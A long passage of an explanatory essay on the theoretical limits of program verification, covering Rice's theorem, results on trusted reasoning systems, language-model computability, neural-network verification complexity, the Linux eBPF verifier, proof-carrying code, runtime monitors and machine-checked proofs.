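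Pérez-Acle proves the result for safety with a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. The paper's version for response has a small error. Its program searches for a certificate and answers only if there is none, but an unlimited search would then never end, so the program would never answer. Limiting the search on input *n* to the first few certificates, as `missed` does, fixes this.

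### What people can prove by assuming that the grader is sound

We have just proved that `missed` is right, although the grader can't pass it. Our proof assumed that the grader is sound. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, turn this difference into a theorem about AI systems. They use three definitions:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, although it may abstain.
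- It is trusted if some group of people assume that it is accurate.
- It is a human-level reasoning system if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a case, the system has some chance above zero of solving it.

They prove that no system can have all three properties. Their Theorem 3.2 concerns the question of whether a program stops on every input. In the simplest version, the system *A* always stops and makes no random choices:

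```
puzzle():
    if A(puzzle) = "stops":
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

As with `contrary`, either definite answer would be wrong, so an accurate *A* must return "don't know", and then `puzzle` stops. Anyone who assumes that *A* is accurate can follow this proof that `puzzle` stops.

The full proof also covers systems that make random choices or may run forever. It uses a program *q*, which receives another program *p* and a supposed record of *A*'s run on *p*. First, *q* checks whether the record is valid, which takes a finite time. If the record is valid and ends with *A* outputting that *p* always stops, *q* runs *p* on the same input and puts "Not" in front of the result. Otherwise, *q* returns 0. If *A* is accurate, *q* always stops, but *A* can never output that it does. If it could, *q* could be given its own text and the record of that run, and its output would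 have to equal itself with "Not" in front, which is impossible.

Theorem 4.4 extends the result to every non-trivial semantic property. Instead of looping or stopping, the program runs either a program that lacks the property or one that has it. The theorem requires *A* to stop on every input, and running *A* must not itself give a program the property. For example, a system that checks programs for harmful actions must not perform such actions while it checks. Panigrahy and Sharan also apply their argument to planning by treating each state of a running program as a position and each step as a move. Finding a sequence of moves that reaches the goal then means showing that the program stops.

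If *A* always stops and makes no random choices, people can work out whether `puzzle` stops without assuming that *A* is accurate. They can run *A* on `puzzle`, see that it returns "don't know", and conclude that `puzzle` stops. Another program could do the same. Only *A* can't use the result, because *A* is still computing it.

The assumption that *A* is accurate matters more when *A* may run forever or make random choices, because no finite number of runs can show that *A* will never give a particular answer. Without this assumption, people can prove only that the program always stops if *A* is accurate. A theorem prover could prove the same statement about itself, but if it also assumed its own accuracy and declared that the program stops, that answer would make it inaccurate.

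A second system that takes *A*'s accuracy as a premise can solve *A*'s unsolvable case, as people can, although it will have an unsolvable case of its own. The difference is therefore between a system and anyone who assumes it is accurate, whether human or machine. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that human reasoning is superior, and they distinguish their result from the arguments of the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose that human mathematical insight goes beyond any machine. A central objection to Lucas and Penrose is that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound.

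People may also be wrong to trust *A*. If *A* returns "stops" for `puzzle`, people who trust *A* have a "proof" that the program stops, when it actually loops forever. Panigrahy and Sharan allow trust to come from testing as well as from proof, and a conclusion that depends on trust from testing is only as certain as the tests.

Their definition of human-level reasoning is also very strict. A system fails it by missing a single case that some human can prove, even if the system is better than every human at everything else. Most people would fail too, because other people can prove things they can't.

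### Graders that make random choices

Pérez-Acle's method turns a coin-flipping grader that is right with probability at least 2/3 on every program into a decider. For *s* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, it simulates the grader for *s* steps on each of the 2ˢ possible sequences of *s* coin flips. It stops when more than half of the sequences have led to "pass" or more than half have led to "fail".

As *s* grows, the fraction for the correct verdict approaches its true probability, which is at least 2/3, so it eventually exceeds 1/2. The fraction for the wrong verdict never exceeds 1/3. The procedure therefore always stops with the correct verdict, which is impossible for an undecidable question. The procedure may be very slow, since 100 coin flips have more than 10³⁰ possible sequences, but a decider only has to finish in finite time.

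The same argument works for any probability above 1/2, not just 2/3. A grader that ignores the program and flips a coin is right with probability exactly 1/2, so no random grader can do better than a coin flip on every program.

Randomness doesn't help a sound grader that may abstain pass more programs. If such a grader has any chance of passing a program, some finite sequence of coin flips leads to a pass. A grader without randomness can try every finite sequence and pass the same programs.

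These results concern the probability of a correct verdict on each program separately. They don't rule out a grader that is right about 99% of the programs customers submit, because that 99% is an average over programs. If the grader always gives the same verdict on the same program, it is wrong every time about the other 1%.

### Calibrated graders

Panigrahy and Sharan also consider systems that may be wrong but whose probabilities must be roughly right. They call a system calibrated if it meets two conditions for every program, including programs that make random choices. If the system answers "halts" with a probability *p* above zero, the program must halt with a probability within 0.25 of *p*. The same must hold for "does not halt" and the probability that the program doesn't halt. A system that always abstains on a program meets both conditions for that program.

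Their Theorem 5.2 states that for every calibrated system *A* that always stops, there is a program that halts with probability at least 0.99 but on which *A* always abstains. The program runs *A* on the program's own text many times to estimate how often *A* answers "halts". It loops forever if it concludes that this probability *p* is above 0.5, and stops if it concludes that it is below. The estimation procedure keeps sampling until it is confident, and it is wrong at most 1% of the time unless *p* is exactly 0.5. The possible values of *p* give four cases:

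- If *p* is above 0.5, the program halts with probability at most 0.01, but calibration requires more than 0.25.
- If *p* is exactly 0.5, the procedure has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching a conclusion. The program therefore halts with probability at most 0.1, but calibration requires at least 0.25.
- If *p* is above zero but below 0.5, the program halts with probability at least 0.99, but calibration requires less than 0.75.
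- If *p* is zero, the program halts with probability at least 0.99, and the condition on "halts" doesn't apply.

A calibrated system must therefore never answer "halts", even though the program almost always does.

The proof doesn't quite show that the system always abstains, because it doesn't rule out the answer "does not halt". The program fails to halt with probability at most 0.01, so with a tolerance of 0.25, a calibrated system can give that answer up to about 26% of the time. The conclusion about human-level reasoning still holds, because the system has no chance of giving the right answer, "halts".

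Calibration usually means something weaker. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain. Similarly, a grader could assign each program a probability of being right and be calibrated on average over the programs people submit. The theorem doesn't rule this out, and it can be easy to achieve. If 80% of submitted programs are right, a grader that reports "80%" for every program is calibrated in this sense, although its reports don't help anyone tell right programs from wrong ones.

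## Finite computers, time limits and language models

The halting argument assumes that programs can use as much memory and time as they need. Real computers have a fixed amount of memory and run for a limited time, so every question about what they will do is decidable. But the general methods for deciding these questions are too slow to use, and a version of the halting argument limits how much faster a grader can be.

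### Why finite memory makes halting decidable

Suppose a computer has *m* bits of memory, counting everything that affects what it does next, including its place in the program. Each bit is 0 or 1, so the computer has at most 2ᵐ states. If it receives no further input and makes no random choices, its present state determines its next one. A run of 2ᵐ steps passes through 2ᵐ + 1 states, counting the first, so some state must occur twice. From then on the computer repeats the same cycle of states forever. A decider can therefore run any program on this computer for 2ᵐ steps and answer "runs forever" if the program hasn't stopped by then.

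The `contrary` program doesn't refute this decider, because the decider doesn't fit into *m* bits. It has to store all *m* bits of the machine it simulates and also count to 2ᵐ. Pérez-Acle proves that every such grader needs about as much memory as the programs it judges. If a grader needed much less, a version of `contrary` built from it would fit into *m* bits, and the grader would be wrong about that program.

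Time is a bigger problem than memory. One kilobyte is 8,192 bits, which allows 2⁸¹⁹² states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. A computer running at 10¹⁸ steps per second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10³⁶ steps.

Some programs do run for that long. A program that uses its kilobyte as a binary counter, adding 1 until every bit is 1, passes through nearly all the states before it stops. But anyone who reads its text can see, without running it, that it will stop. So the huge number of states doesn't prove that a grader needs a huge amount of time, since the grader might find a shortcut for every program.

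### Why a time limit doesn't make grading fast

Suppose that a company stops every program after *T* steps, and wants to know in advance whether a program will print anything false before then. This is decidable, because a grader can run the program for *T* steps. To see whether a grader could always answer sooner by reading the text, consider this program, which has access to its own text:

```
defy():
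    if grader(defy, T) = "pass":
        print "2 + 2 = 5"
    else:
        stop
```

Suppose the grader answers well before *T* steps have passed. If it answers "pass", `defy` prints a false statement before the deadline, so the grader should have failed it. If it answers "fail", `defy` stops without printing anything, so the grader should have passed it. The grader can be right only if it takes so long that `defy` has no time left to print, in which case the correct answer is "pass".

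Pérez-Acle proves this for any grader that is right about the first *T* steps of every program. On a standard model of a computer with random-access memory, `defy` can run the grader with only a constant slowdown, so the grader must run for at least a fixed fraction of *T* steps when it judges `defy`. The text of `defy` contains the grader's code, whose length doesn't depend on *T*, and the digits of *T*. Making *T* a thousand times larger adds only about 10 bits to the text but makes the grader run about a thousand times longer. Pérez-Acle also ran several graders, each against its own version of `defy`. Only the one that used all the time allowed was always right.

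Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for systems that may abstain. An accurate system must answer "don't know" for some program that doesn't halt within *T* steps, unless the system itself runs for nearly *T* steps.

These results apply to the choice between checking a program in advance and running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that can block forbidden operations as they happen. Running the program in the sandbox takes about *T* steps. In the worst case, a check that is always right can be faster only by a constant factor, so a check that is much faster on every program must sometimes abstain or make mistakes. A certificate supplied by the program's author might make checking faster, but nobody knows whether short, quickly checkable certificates always exist, even for programs that do break the rule within *T* steps.

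Pérez-Acle applies the theorem to finite machines by setting *T* to 2ᵐ, and concludes that "finite does not mean feasible". But the grader in this result must be right about the first 2ᵐ steps of every program, including programs that use more than *m* bits, and `defy` may be one of these because it has to run the grader. Nobody has proved that a grader needs exponential time if it has to judge only programs that stay within *m* bits. Such a proof would solve a famous open problem by showing that some problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory take more than a polynomial amount of time. (A polynomial amount grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.) Still, every known method that works for all *m*-bit programs takes exponential time in the worst case.

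### Can a language model run any program?

The theorem covers language models used as graders. It may also limit predictions about a language model's own output, depending on what the model can compute.

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. Software running the model picks one of these tokens, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Most language models are transformers, neural networks in which each position in the text collects information from other positions through a mechanism called attention. A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, and this limit is called its context window.

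A model with a fixed window and fixed numerical precision is a finite function, so a large enough table could replace it. For example, 100,000 possible tokens and a window of 1,000 tokens allow 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different full windows. If the software always picks the most likely token and the model's input is only the latest 1,000 tokens, the output must eventually stop or start repeating. Every question about such a model's future output is therefore decidable, with the same kind of demand on computing resources as for a computer with *m* bits.

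A longer window alone would not turn the model into a general computer. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a transformer with fixed weights and fixed numerical precision cannot do arithmetic correctly on inputs of every length, even if it can read inputs of any length and write out intermediate steps. Each extra "+ 1" in the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … changes the right answer, but such a transformer eventually can't distinguish the longer sum from the shorter one. The cause is rounding, which makes its codes for positions in the text repeat and turns very small attention weights into zero.

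Unlimited precision doesn't fully solve the problem. In a transformer with *L* layers, changing any one token except the last in an input of length *n* changes the next-token scores by at most a constant times (ln *n*)ᴸ⁻¹/*n*, which approaches zero as *n* grows. If that change alters the right answer, the model can't get both inputs right and keep a fixed margin between its first choice and the alternatives as inputs get longer.

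Other papers reach the opposite conclusion from different assumptions. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) proves that a common type of transformer is Turing-complete, meaning it can run any program. But its transformers don't round attention scores to a fixed precision, and their attention becomes sharper as the input gets longer. Models on real hardware round their numbers, so Qiao and colleagues' result for fixed precision describes them better.

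The situation changes when the model can use memory outside its window. Qiao and colleagues prove that fixed-precision transformers running in a loop with a memory and simple tools can carry out any computation. The transformers can work on a small piece of the problem at a time and never need to read a very long input.

### The 2024 proof and what untrained models add

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, had already shown that an existing model could run any program in this way. They used Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 and a Lag system, a simple model of computation from 1963 that stores a string of symbols. At each step, a Lag system reads the first few symbols, looks up a rule for them, adds the rule's output to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol.

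The proof had three steps:

1. They showed how to translate any Turing machine into a Lag system that reads two symbols at a time.
2. They translated a small universal Turing machine, which has 15 states and two tape symbols and can simulate every other Turing machine. The result was a Lag system with 262 symbols and 2,027 rules.
3. They wrote a prompt containing the rules, gave the model this prompt with each of the 2,027 pairs of symbols that have a rule, and checked that it always returned the right output.

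A finite check was enough because the model's input is never more than the prompt and two symbols. Its choices also had no randomness, so if it applies each rule correctly once, it will apply it correctly every time. The string outside the window can then grow to any length without making any step harder.

Sixteen of the rules lengthen the string by adding two symbols instead of one. Without these rules, the string would keep its original length, and Schuurmans and colleagues prove that such a system can't run every program.

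The method was far too slow for practical use. By the paper's step counts, moving the simulated machine's reading head one place to the right on a string of 100 symbols takes 980,400 calls to the model. A table with 2,027 entries could replace the model, so we learn more from the proof about the loop and the growing string than about the model's abilities.

Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, support this reading. They repeated the proof on Meta's Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct with a smaller set of 1,857 rules, and then on untrained models with random weights. An untrained model can't follow a written prompt, so they kept the model's own weights fixed and trained two other networks, one to encode the symbols as inputs for the model and one to decode its outputs. Above a minimum size, which depended on the type of network,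 they found codes that made untrained models apply every rule correctly.

They conclude that training doesn't give a model its computational power but makes it easier to program, because people can then instruct it in ordinary language. This is plausible, although the untrained models needed a specially trained code to do anything useful. They also argue that language models fail reasoning tests because of the prompt, not because of an inherent computational limit. That is harder to accept, because their proof guarantees only that a suitable prompt exists for a model in a loop with an unlimited string. The prompt may be impossible to find, or the computation may take too long. The proof also doesn't cover a model that has to answer within its ordinary context window.

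The halting argument applies to such a loop if its memory is unlimited. The starting string can describe any program and input, so no decider can tell, for every starting string, whether the system will ever stop. This is true even for one fixed model with one fixed prompt. An actual AI agent that saves notes or runs code has finite storage, though usually far more than a kilobyte, so the finite-memory argument applies to it.

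### How hard it is to verify a neural network

A single pass through a network is hard to verify because of the number of possible inputs. Halting isn't the difficulty, since a single pass has no loop and always ends.

A feed-forward neural network takes a fixed number of numerical inputs and passes them through layers of units. Each unit calculates a weighted sum and usually applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The reachability problem is to decide whether any input within given limits leads to an output within other given limits, with both sets of limits written as linear equations and inequalities. For example, the inputs could be all images that differ only slightly from a photo of a stop sign, and the outputs could be those that classify the image as a speed limit sign.

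This problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, and NP-complete if every other problem in NP also reduces to it in polynomial time. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, explain that the certificate is a list of which ReLU units receive a negative sum. The list determines whether each unit outputs zero or passes its sum on unchanged, which makes the whole network linear. Standard methods can then quickly find a suitable input or show that this list allows none. But a network with 300 units has about 10⁹⁰ possible lists. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method solves all cases in polynomial time.

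Simplifying the network doesn't make the problem much easier. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repairs flaws in the original proof and traces the difficulty to the number of ReLU units. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) shows that the problem is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) even with a single hidden layer and one output. The title of *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) indicates that the hardness doesn't depend on finely tuned weights.

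The original results assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Alsmann and colleagues prove that the problem is still NP-complete when the network's numbers have a fixed format, even if the specification can refer to individual bits. An earlier result had suggested that rounding makes verification harder, at least as hard as any problem that a program can solve with polynomial memory. Alsmann and colleagues attribute this extra difficulty to bit-level specifications, but their own theorem shows that such specifications aren't enough to cause it. The earlier result also differs in its networks, which have exact weights but run in a separately chosen number format.

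Transformers are harder to verify because their inputs can have any length. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied encoders, transformers that read a whole text and then accept or reject it. They asked whether an encoder accepts any text at all. A spam filter's owner could use this question to find out whether any message with a known malicious link gets through. The answer depends on the encoder's precision and on the length of the texts:

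| Precision and position codes | Length of text | Does the encoder accept any text? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact numbers | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Precision that grows with the logarithm of the length | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Exact numbers | At most *n* | Decidable; NP-complete if *n* is in tally marks, NEXPTIME-complete if in binary |
| Fixed precision, repeating position codes | Unlimited | Decidable, in NEXPTIME |
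| Fixed precision, any position codes | Unlimited | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |

NEXPTIME is like NP, but allows exponentially long certificates and exponential time to check them. How the limit *n* is written matters because mathematicians measure difficulty against the length of the question, and a few binary digits can describe a very large limit.

The undecidability proof uses tiling puzzles, in which a player must arrange square tiles so that neighbours match. A text can describe an arrangement tile by tile, and an encoder can check the matches. The encoder then accepts some text exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and no program can decide for every such puzzle whether it has one. The proof uses hardmax attention, which draws only on the positions with the highest score. Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether the proof also works for softmax attention, the smoother kind in common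 use.

In *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study fixed-precision transformers with unique hard attention, in which each position takes information from just one other position. They prove that deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text, or whether two of them accept the same texts, is EXPSPACE-complete. EXPSPACE contains the problems that programs can solve with an exponential amount of memory, and "complete" again means that every problem in the class reduces to each of these two. Mathematicians have proved that no polynomial-time method can solve every case of an EXPSPACE-complete problem, but the same claim about NP-complete problems is still a conjecture.

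The proof shows that a small transformer can check an enormous count. The transformer's size grows only polynomially with *n*, but the shortest text it accepts has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols. For *n* = 10, that is more than 10³⁰⁸ symbols, so trying texts in order of length would never find it in practice. The hardness holds even if all the transformer's numbers are fixed-precision integers. But the proof is for unique hard attention and doesn't establish the same hardness for softmax attention. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave the succinctness of fixed-precision softmax transformers to future work.

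All these results concern the hardest networks of each kind. A particular trained network may be much easier to verify, especially if it doesn't contain a giant counter. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that can't implement such counters. They also note that tools for verifying feed-forward networks have improved substantially, but that verifying transformers is still largely infeasible.

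Even an undecidable problem can have many easy cases. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, worked with C-RASP, a small programming language designed to express what transformers can compute. One C-RASP program, for example, checks whether brackets balance by counting them. No algorithm can decide for every C-RASP program whether it accepts at least one text. Yet when they translated their test programs into a language that existing verification software accepts, finding and verifying a program took at most 300 seconds in total for each benchmark. They learned these programs from examples rather than extracting them from trained transformers, so a proof about one of the programs doesn't guarantee anything about a neural network trained for the same task.

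## How verification tools work despite the theorem

Engineers verify real programs every day without contradicting Rice's theorem. The theorem rules out a tool that handles every program, always gives an answer, is never wrong, and works before the program runs without help from its author. A tool that drops any one of these requirements can meet the rest. Some tools accept only certain programs, and others sometimes give no answer or raise false alarms. Others check programs as they run or require the author to supply a proof.

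### Accepting only some programs

A programming language can rule out infinite loops by allowing only "repeat *n* times" loops, with *n* fixed before the loop starts, and by not letting functions call themselves. Programs in this language may take a very long time, but they all stop, so a grader can decide whether they halt by always answering "yes".

Such a language can't express every program that stops. One that it must lack is its own interpreter, a program `run(p, n)` that returns the output of program *p* on input *n*. The interpreter would always stop, because every program it runs stops. But if the language could express it, the language could also express this program:

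```
d(p):
    return run(p, p) + 1
```

`d` would return `run(d, d) + 1` when given its own text. But `run(d, d)` is whatever `d` returns on its own text, so this number would have to equal itself plus 1. An unrestricted language avoids this contradiction because `d` runs forever on its own text.

Correctness can remain undecidable even when every program stops. The program *Q* doubles a number correctly unless *M* has stopped within *n* steps. It needs only a loop with a fixed count, so a programmer could write it in the restricted language. No grader can decide, for every such program, whether it always gives the right answer.

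Linux applies a restriction of this kind to the small programs that users can load into its kernel, the core of the operating system. These programs use a format called eBPF and can, for example, filter network traffic. A faulty one could crash the machine, so a part of the kernel called the verifier examines each program first. According to *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026), the verifier checks that the program uses memory safely, has bounded control flow and stops on every input. It explores the program's possible paths instruction by instruction, and rejects any program that it can't prove safe or that takes too long to explore.

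A program can pass the verifier's checks and still produce the wrong output, for example by counting outgoing packets when it was meant to count incoming ones. A rejection is also weak evidence of a fault, because the verifier rejects many safe programs.

### Why static analysis raises false alarms

The verifier is a static analyser, a tool that examines a program's text without running it on actual inputs. Since it can't try every input, it calculates with sets of possible values. In interval analysis, the tool keeps only the lowest and highest value that each variable might have, and uses rules such as these:

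- [*a*, *b*] + [*c*, *d*] = [*a* + *c*, *b* + *d*]
- [*a*, *b*] − [*c*, *d*] = [*a* − *d*, *b* − *c*]

The second rule holds because a difference is smallest when the first number is as small as possible and the second as large as possible.

If *x* is between 0 and 10, the tool computes the range of *x* + 5 as [5, 15]. This interval doesn't contain 0, so the tool has proved with one addition that dividing by *x* + 5 is safe for every possible *x*.

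Now suppose the program uses *x* − *x* as a position in a list, where negative positions are forbidden. The tool computes [0, 10] − [0, 10] = [−10, 10] and raises an alarm. The alarm is false, because *x* − *x* is always 0. The subtraction rule treats the two copies of *x* as if they could have different values, since an interval holds no information about how one value depends on another.

The analysis is still sound because its intervals include every possible value, even though they may also include impossible ones. A program that passes is therefore safe.

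Loops make the tool even less precise. If a counter starts at 0 and a loop keeps adding 1, the tool computes [0, 0], then [0, 1], then [0, 2], and might never finish. A common solution, called widening, replaces the growing upper limit with infinity after a few rounds. The new interval covers every value the counter could take later, so the analysis stops. But the interval may also include values the counter never reaches.

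Cai and colleagues describe a safe program that the Linux verifier rejects for the same reason as in the *x* − *x* example. The program has 800 bytes of memory. It writes *x* bytes at the start, where *x* is between 0 and 800, and then writes at most 800 − *x* bytes right after them. The second write can't go past byte *x* + (800 − *x*) = 800. But the verifier computes the range [0, 800] for both the starting position and the length of the second write, adds them to get [0, 1600], and rejects the program because the computed range extends to byte 1600.

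A developer could add a rule for this case, or make the verifier track relations between variables. Cai and colleagues note that this would make the kernel's code more complex and slower. No number of such improvements could remove every false alarm for programs in an unrestricted language, because a sound analyser that always stopped and never raised a false alarm would decide whether programs are safe, which the theorem rules out.

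False alarms take up developers' time. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examined 72 code changes that developers of popular eBPF projects had made to get past the verifier, and confirmed that the original program was safe in every case. In 27 of them, the developers had to break up a large program that exceeded the verifier's limits. The developers of one program, BMC, split it into seven.

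Even a trivial program can fail verification. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) gives an example that reads a number, adds 1 and keeps only the last binary digit. The source code is correct, but the verifier rejects the compiled version when compiler optimisation is off.

Developers can remove some kinds of false alarm without letting unsafe programs through. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) tested a change that helps the verifier detect impossible paths through a program. The standard verifier rejected five safe programs because of faults on paths that could never run, and the changed version accepted all five. The two versions gave the same verdicts on 5,563 other test cases, including 1,514 programs that the verifier should reject.

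### Requiring a certificate

A tool can also leave the hard part, proving that the program is safe, to the program's author. The tool then only has to check the proof the author supplies. This approach is called proof-carrying code.

Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, proposed letting the Linux verifier use proofs found outside the kernel. When the verifier can't establish that a step is safe, it writes a formula that would be true if the program reached that step and failed the safety check. It sends the formula to a solver, a program outside the kernel that searches for a proof that the formula can never be true. If the solver finds one, the kernel checks the proof and the verifier continues.

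For the program with 800 bytes, the formula states that *x* is between 0 and 800 and that *x* + (800 − *x*) is greater than 800. Cai and colleagues print a proof of 33 steps that this is impossible. Twenty of the steps deal with conversions between 64-bit and 32-bit numbers. The main argument is short:

1. Rewrite 800 − *x* as 800 + (−*x*).
2. Cancel *x* and −*x*, so that the second write ends at exactly 800.
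3. Replace the end position in the formula with 800, which gives 800 > 800.
4. This is false, so the formula can't be true.

The kernel doesn't have to rely on the solver being correct, because a faulty proof should fail the check. According to Sun, solvers have more than 500,000 lines of code, while the proof checker has about 5,000 and can check an 8-megabyte proof within three seconds.

Sun reports that with this method the verifier accepted 403 of 512 programs that it had previously rejected, or about four-fifths. When Alexei Starovoitov, a Linux maintainer, asked where the programs came from, Sun replied that they were what remained of 1,588 files after removing duplicates, and that many of the files came from compiling the same source code with different settings. Starovoitov had looked at many of the failures and found that lots of them were similar, so the method would not necessarily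 remove the same share of all false alarms.

Safety now depends on the proof checker, and Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it. It accepted two kinds of proof step without checking them. One kind cancels *x* and −*x*, and the whole 33-step proof depends on it. The proof happened to be valid, but an attacker could have used the same kind of step to assert a false equation. Cai and colleagues forged certificates that made the checker accept unsafe programs.

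They then wrote a replacement, Keel, and proved that it accepts a certificate only if the formula is impossible. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because they had to prove only one program correct and could design it to make the proof possible. Their proof still relies on other software, including the compiler and the part of the verifier that writes the formula. For speed and simplicity, Keel rejects some valid certificates, including any that would require it to examine an expression nested more than 32 levels deep.

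### Watching the program while it runs

A monitor, such as a sandbox, blocks forbidden operations as a program attempts them, so it doesn't need to predict what the program will do. For outputs, we can do the same by putting any program *p* inside another program that checks its answers:

```
checked(x):
    y = p(x)
    if y meets the specification for x:
        return y
    else:
        return "no answer"
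```

If the specification is decidable, `checked` never returns a wrong answer, whatever *p* does. For example, we could use an unverified sorting program and still never receive an unsorted list. But we don't find out in advance whether *p* is right, and if *p* runs forever, so does `checked`. With a time limit, `checked` would always stop, but it would sometimes return "no answer" when *p* only needed longer.

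Ethereum, a network on which people run programs that handle digital money, limits how much computation each transaction can use. Pérez-Acle points out that this changes the question from what a program will ever do to what it will do within the limit. A monitor changes what the program does instead of evaluating the program as written.

A monitor can enforce a ban on an operation if it can step in before the operation takes effect. It can't make a stuck program produce a right answer. Stopping a program partway can also cause harm, for example if the program has taken money from one account but not yet paid it into another.

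### Which programs a gatekeeper must accept

Pérez-Acle states a general condition for checking programs before they run. Let *P* be the set of good programs, *O* the programs that a gatekeeper is obliged to accept, and *A* the programs that it does accept. The gatekeeper meets its obligations and lets nothing bad through if

*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*.

The gatekeeper must accept every program in *O* and no bad program. It may accept or reject good programs outside *O*.

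By Theorem 4 of the paper, a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict exists exactly when some decidable set *A* fits between *O* and *P*. If the gatekeeper may leave some programs waiting forever, *A* only has to be recognisable. In the proof, a decider for *A* serves as the gatekeeper, and conversely, any gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict decides the set of programs it accepts. The same argument works for the recognisable case.

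If the gatekeeper must accept every good program, *O* equals *P*, so *A* must equal *P* too. For a property covered by Rice's theorem, no decidable *A* equals *P*. But a smaller *O* can make the task easy. Pérez-Acle's simplest example is the set of two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. All of them are safe, and a gatekeeper can recognise them from their text.

The condition doesn't guarantee that *A* is large enough to be useful. Pérez-Acle tested the rule "accept a machine if it contains no forbidden operation anywhere" on every machine of a simple type with three to five states. The rule never accepted an unsafe machine, but it accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and only 47.3% of those with five. These machines are finite, so an exact method exists, and the rule misses safe machines only because it is crude.

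Developers also need to know which programs a gatekeeper will accept. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* describes the Linux verifier's requirements as complex and often undocumented. Without a clear *O*, developers can only rewrite a rejected program and try again.

### Checking a proof and finding one

A formal proof is a finite list of steps, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule. A checker goes through the list once and compares each step with the axioms and rules. The check doesn't depend on why anyone chose those steps, and it can confirm a claim about infinitely many cases because the proof itself is finite.

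Finding a proof may be impossible, because a true statement may have none. If a proof does exist, a program can find it by trying all texts in order of length, but no program can calculate in advance how long the search might take. Suppose that one could calculate, for every provable statement, a limit on the length of its shortest proof. We could then decide halting as follows:

1. Take the statement "*M* stops on *w*" and calculate its limit.
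2. Check every text up to that length.
3. Answer "stops" if one of them is a proof of the statement, and "runs forever" if none is.

Suppose a program could calculate, for any statement, a length within which a proof must appear if one exists. We could then decide whether a program *M* halts by checking every possible proof of "*M* halts" up to that length. If *M* halts, a record of its run gives a proof, so the search would find one. If *M* runs forever, the search would find none, provided that the axioms don't prove false statements about halting. No program can decide halting, so no program can calculate such a limit. Some short provable statements therefore have only extremely long proofs.

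Mathematicians increasingly rely on the difference between finding a proof and checking one. Leonardo de Moura began developing the proof checker Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that code was correct. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a Lean-checked proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009.

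The conjecture concerns polynomials whose variables are all 0 or 1 and whose values stay between 0 and 1. The influence of a variable measures how much the value changes, on average, when that variable switches between 0 and 1. The conjecture is that if the polynomial's values vary by a fixed amount overall, some variable has an influence of at least 1 divided by a fixed power of the degree, however many variables there are. This implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the input than an ordinary computer needs. There are infinitely many such polynomials, so testing examples could never have confirmed the conjecture.

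According to *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), a startup's research system using an unreleased Anthropic model had a complete proof on the third day of a run. Lean accepted the proof. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had not yet understood the proof but believed it because it has a Lean certificate and because human experts had read and understood it. He also recalled writing in 2019 about an earlier attempted proof that turned out to be wrong.

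Sometimes a proof is certified before anyone understands it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. That proof had a Lean certificate, but Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of the 372 proofs so far. A certificate gives strong grounds to believe such a result, as long as Lean's checker is sound and the formal statement means what people intended.

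The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that verification is not easier than generation in general. His counterexample is that anyone can write a program that halts, such as one that does nothing, but no program can verify halting for every program it receives. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth's best guess is that this is his main disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. On this account, Christiano thinks that solutions are generally easy to check, which would mean that people can safely delegate a lot of work and check the results.

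Wentworth's example is correct, but it compares writing one program of our choice with judging any program at all. If we ask for a program that halts and receive one we can't judge, we can send it back and ask for a simpler one or for a proof. Similarly, anyone with a computer can multiply two 500-digit primes, but someone who receives only the product has no publicly known fast way to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the sender includes the primes, the recipient can easily check.

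Verification is therefore easy when the work comes with a certificate, and can be much harder without one. The difficulty also depends on the type of claim. An attacker can often prove that a program has a security flaw by breaking in, but showing that it has none requires a proof that covers every possible attack, and such a proof may be hard to find or may not exist.

### How often hard cases arise

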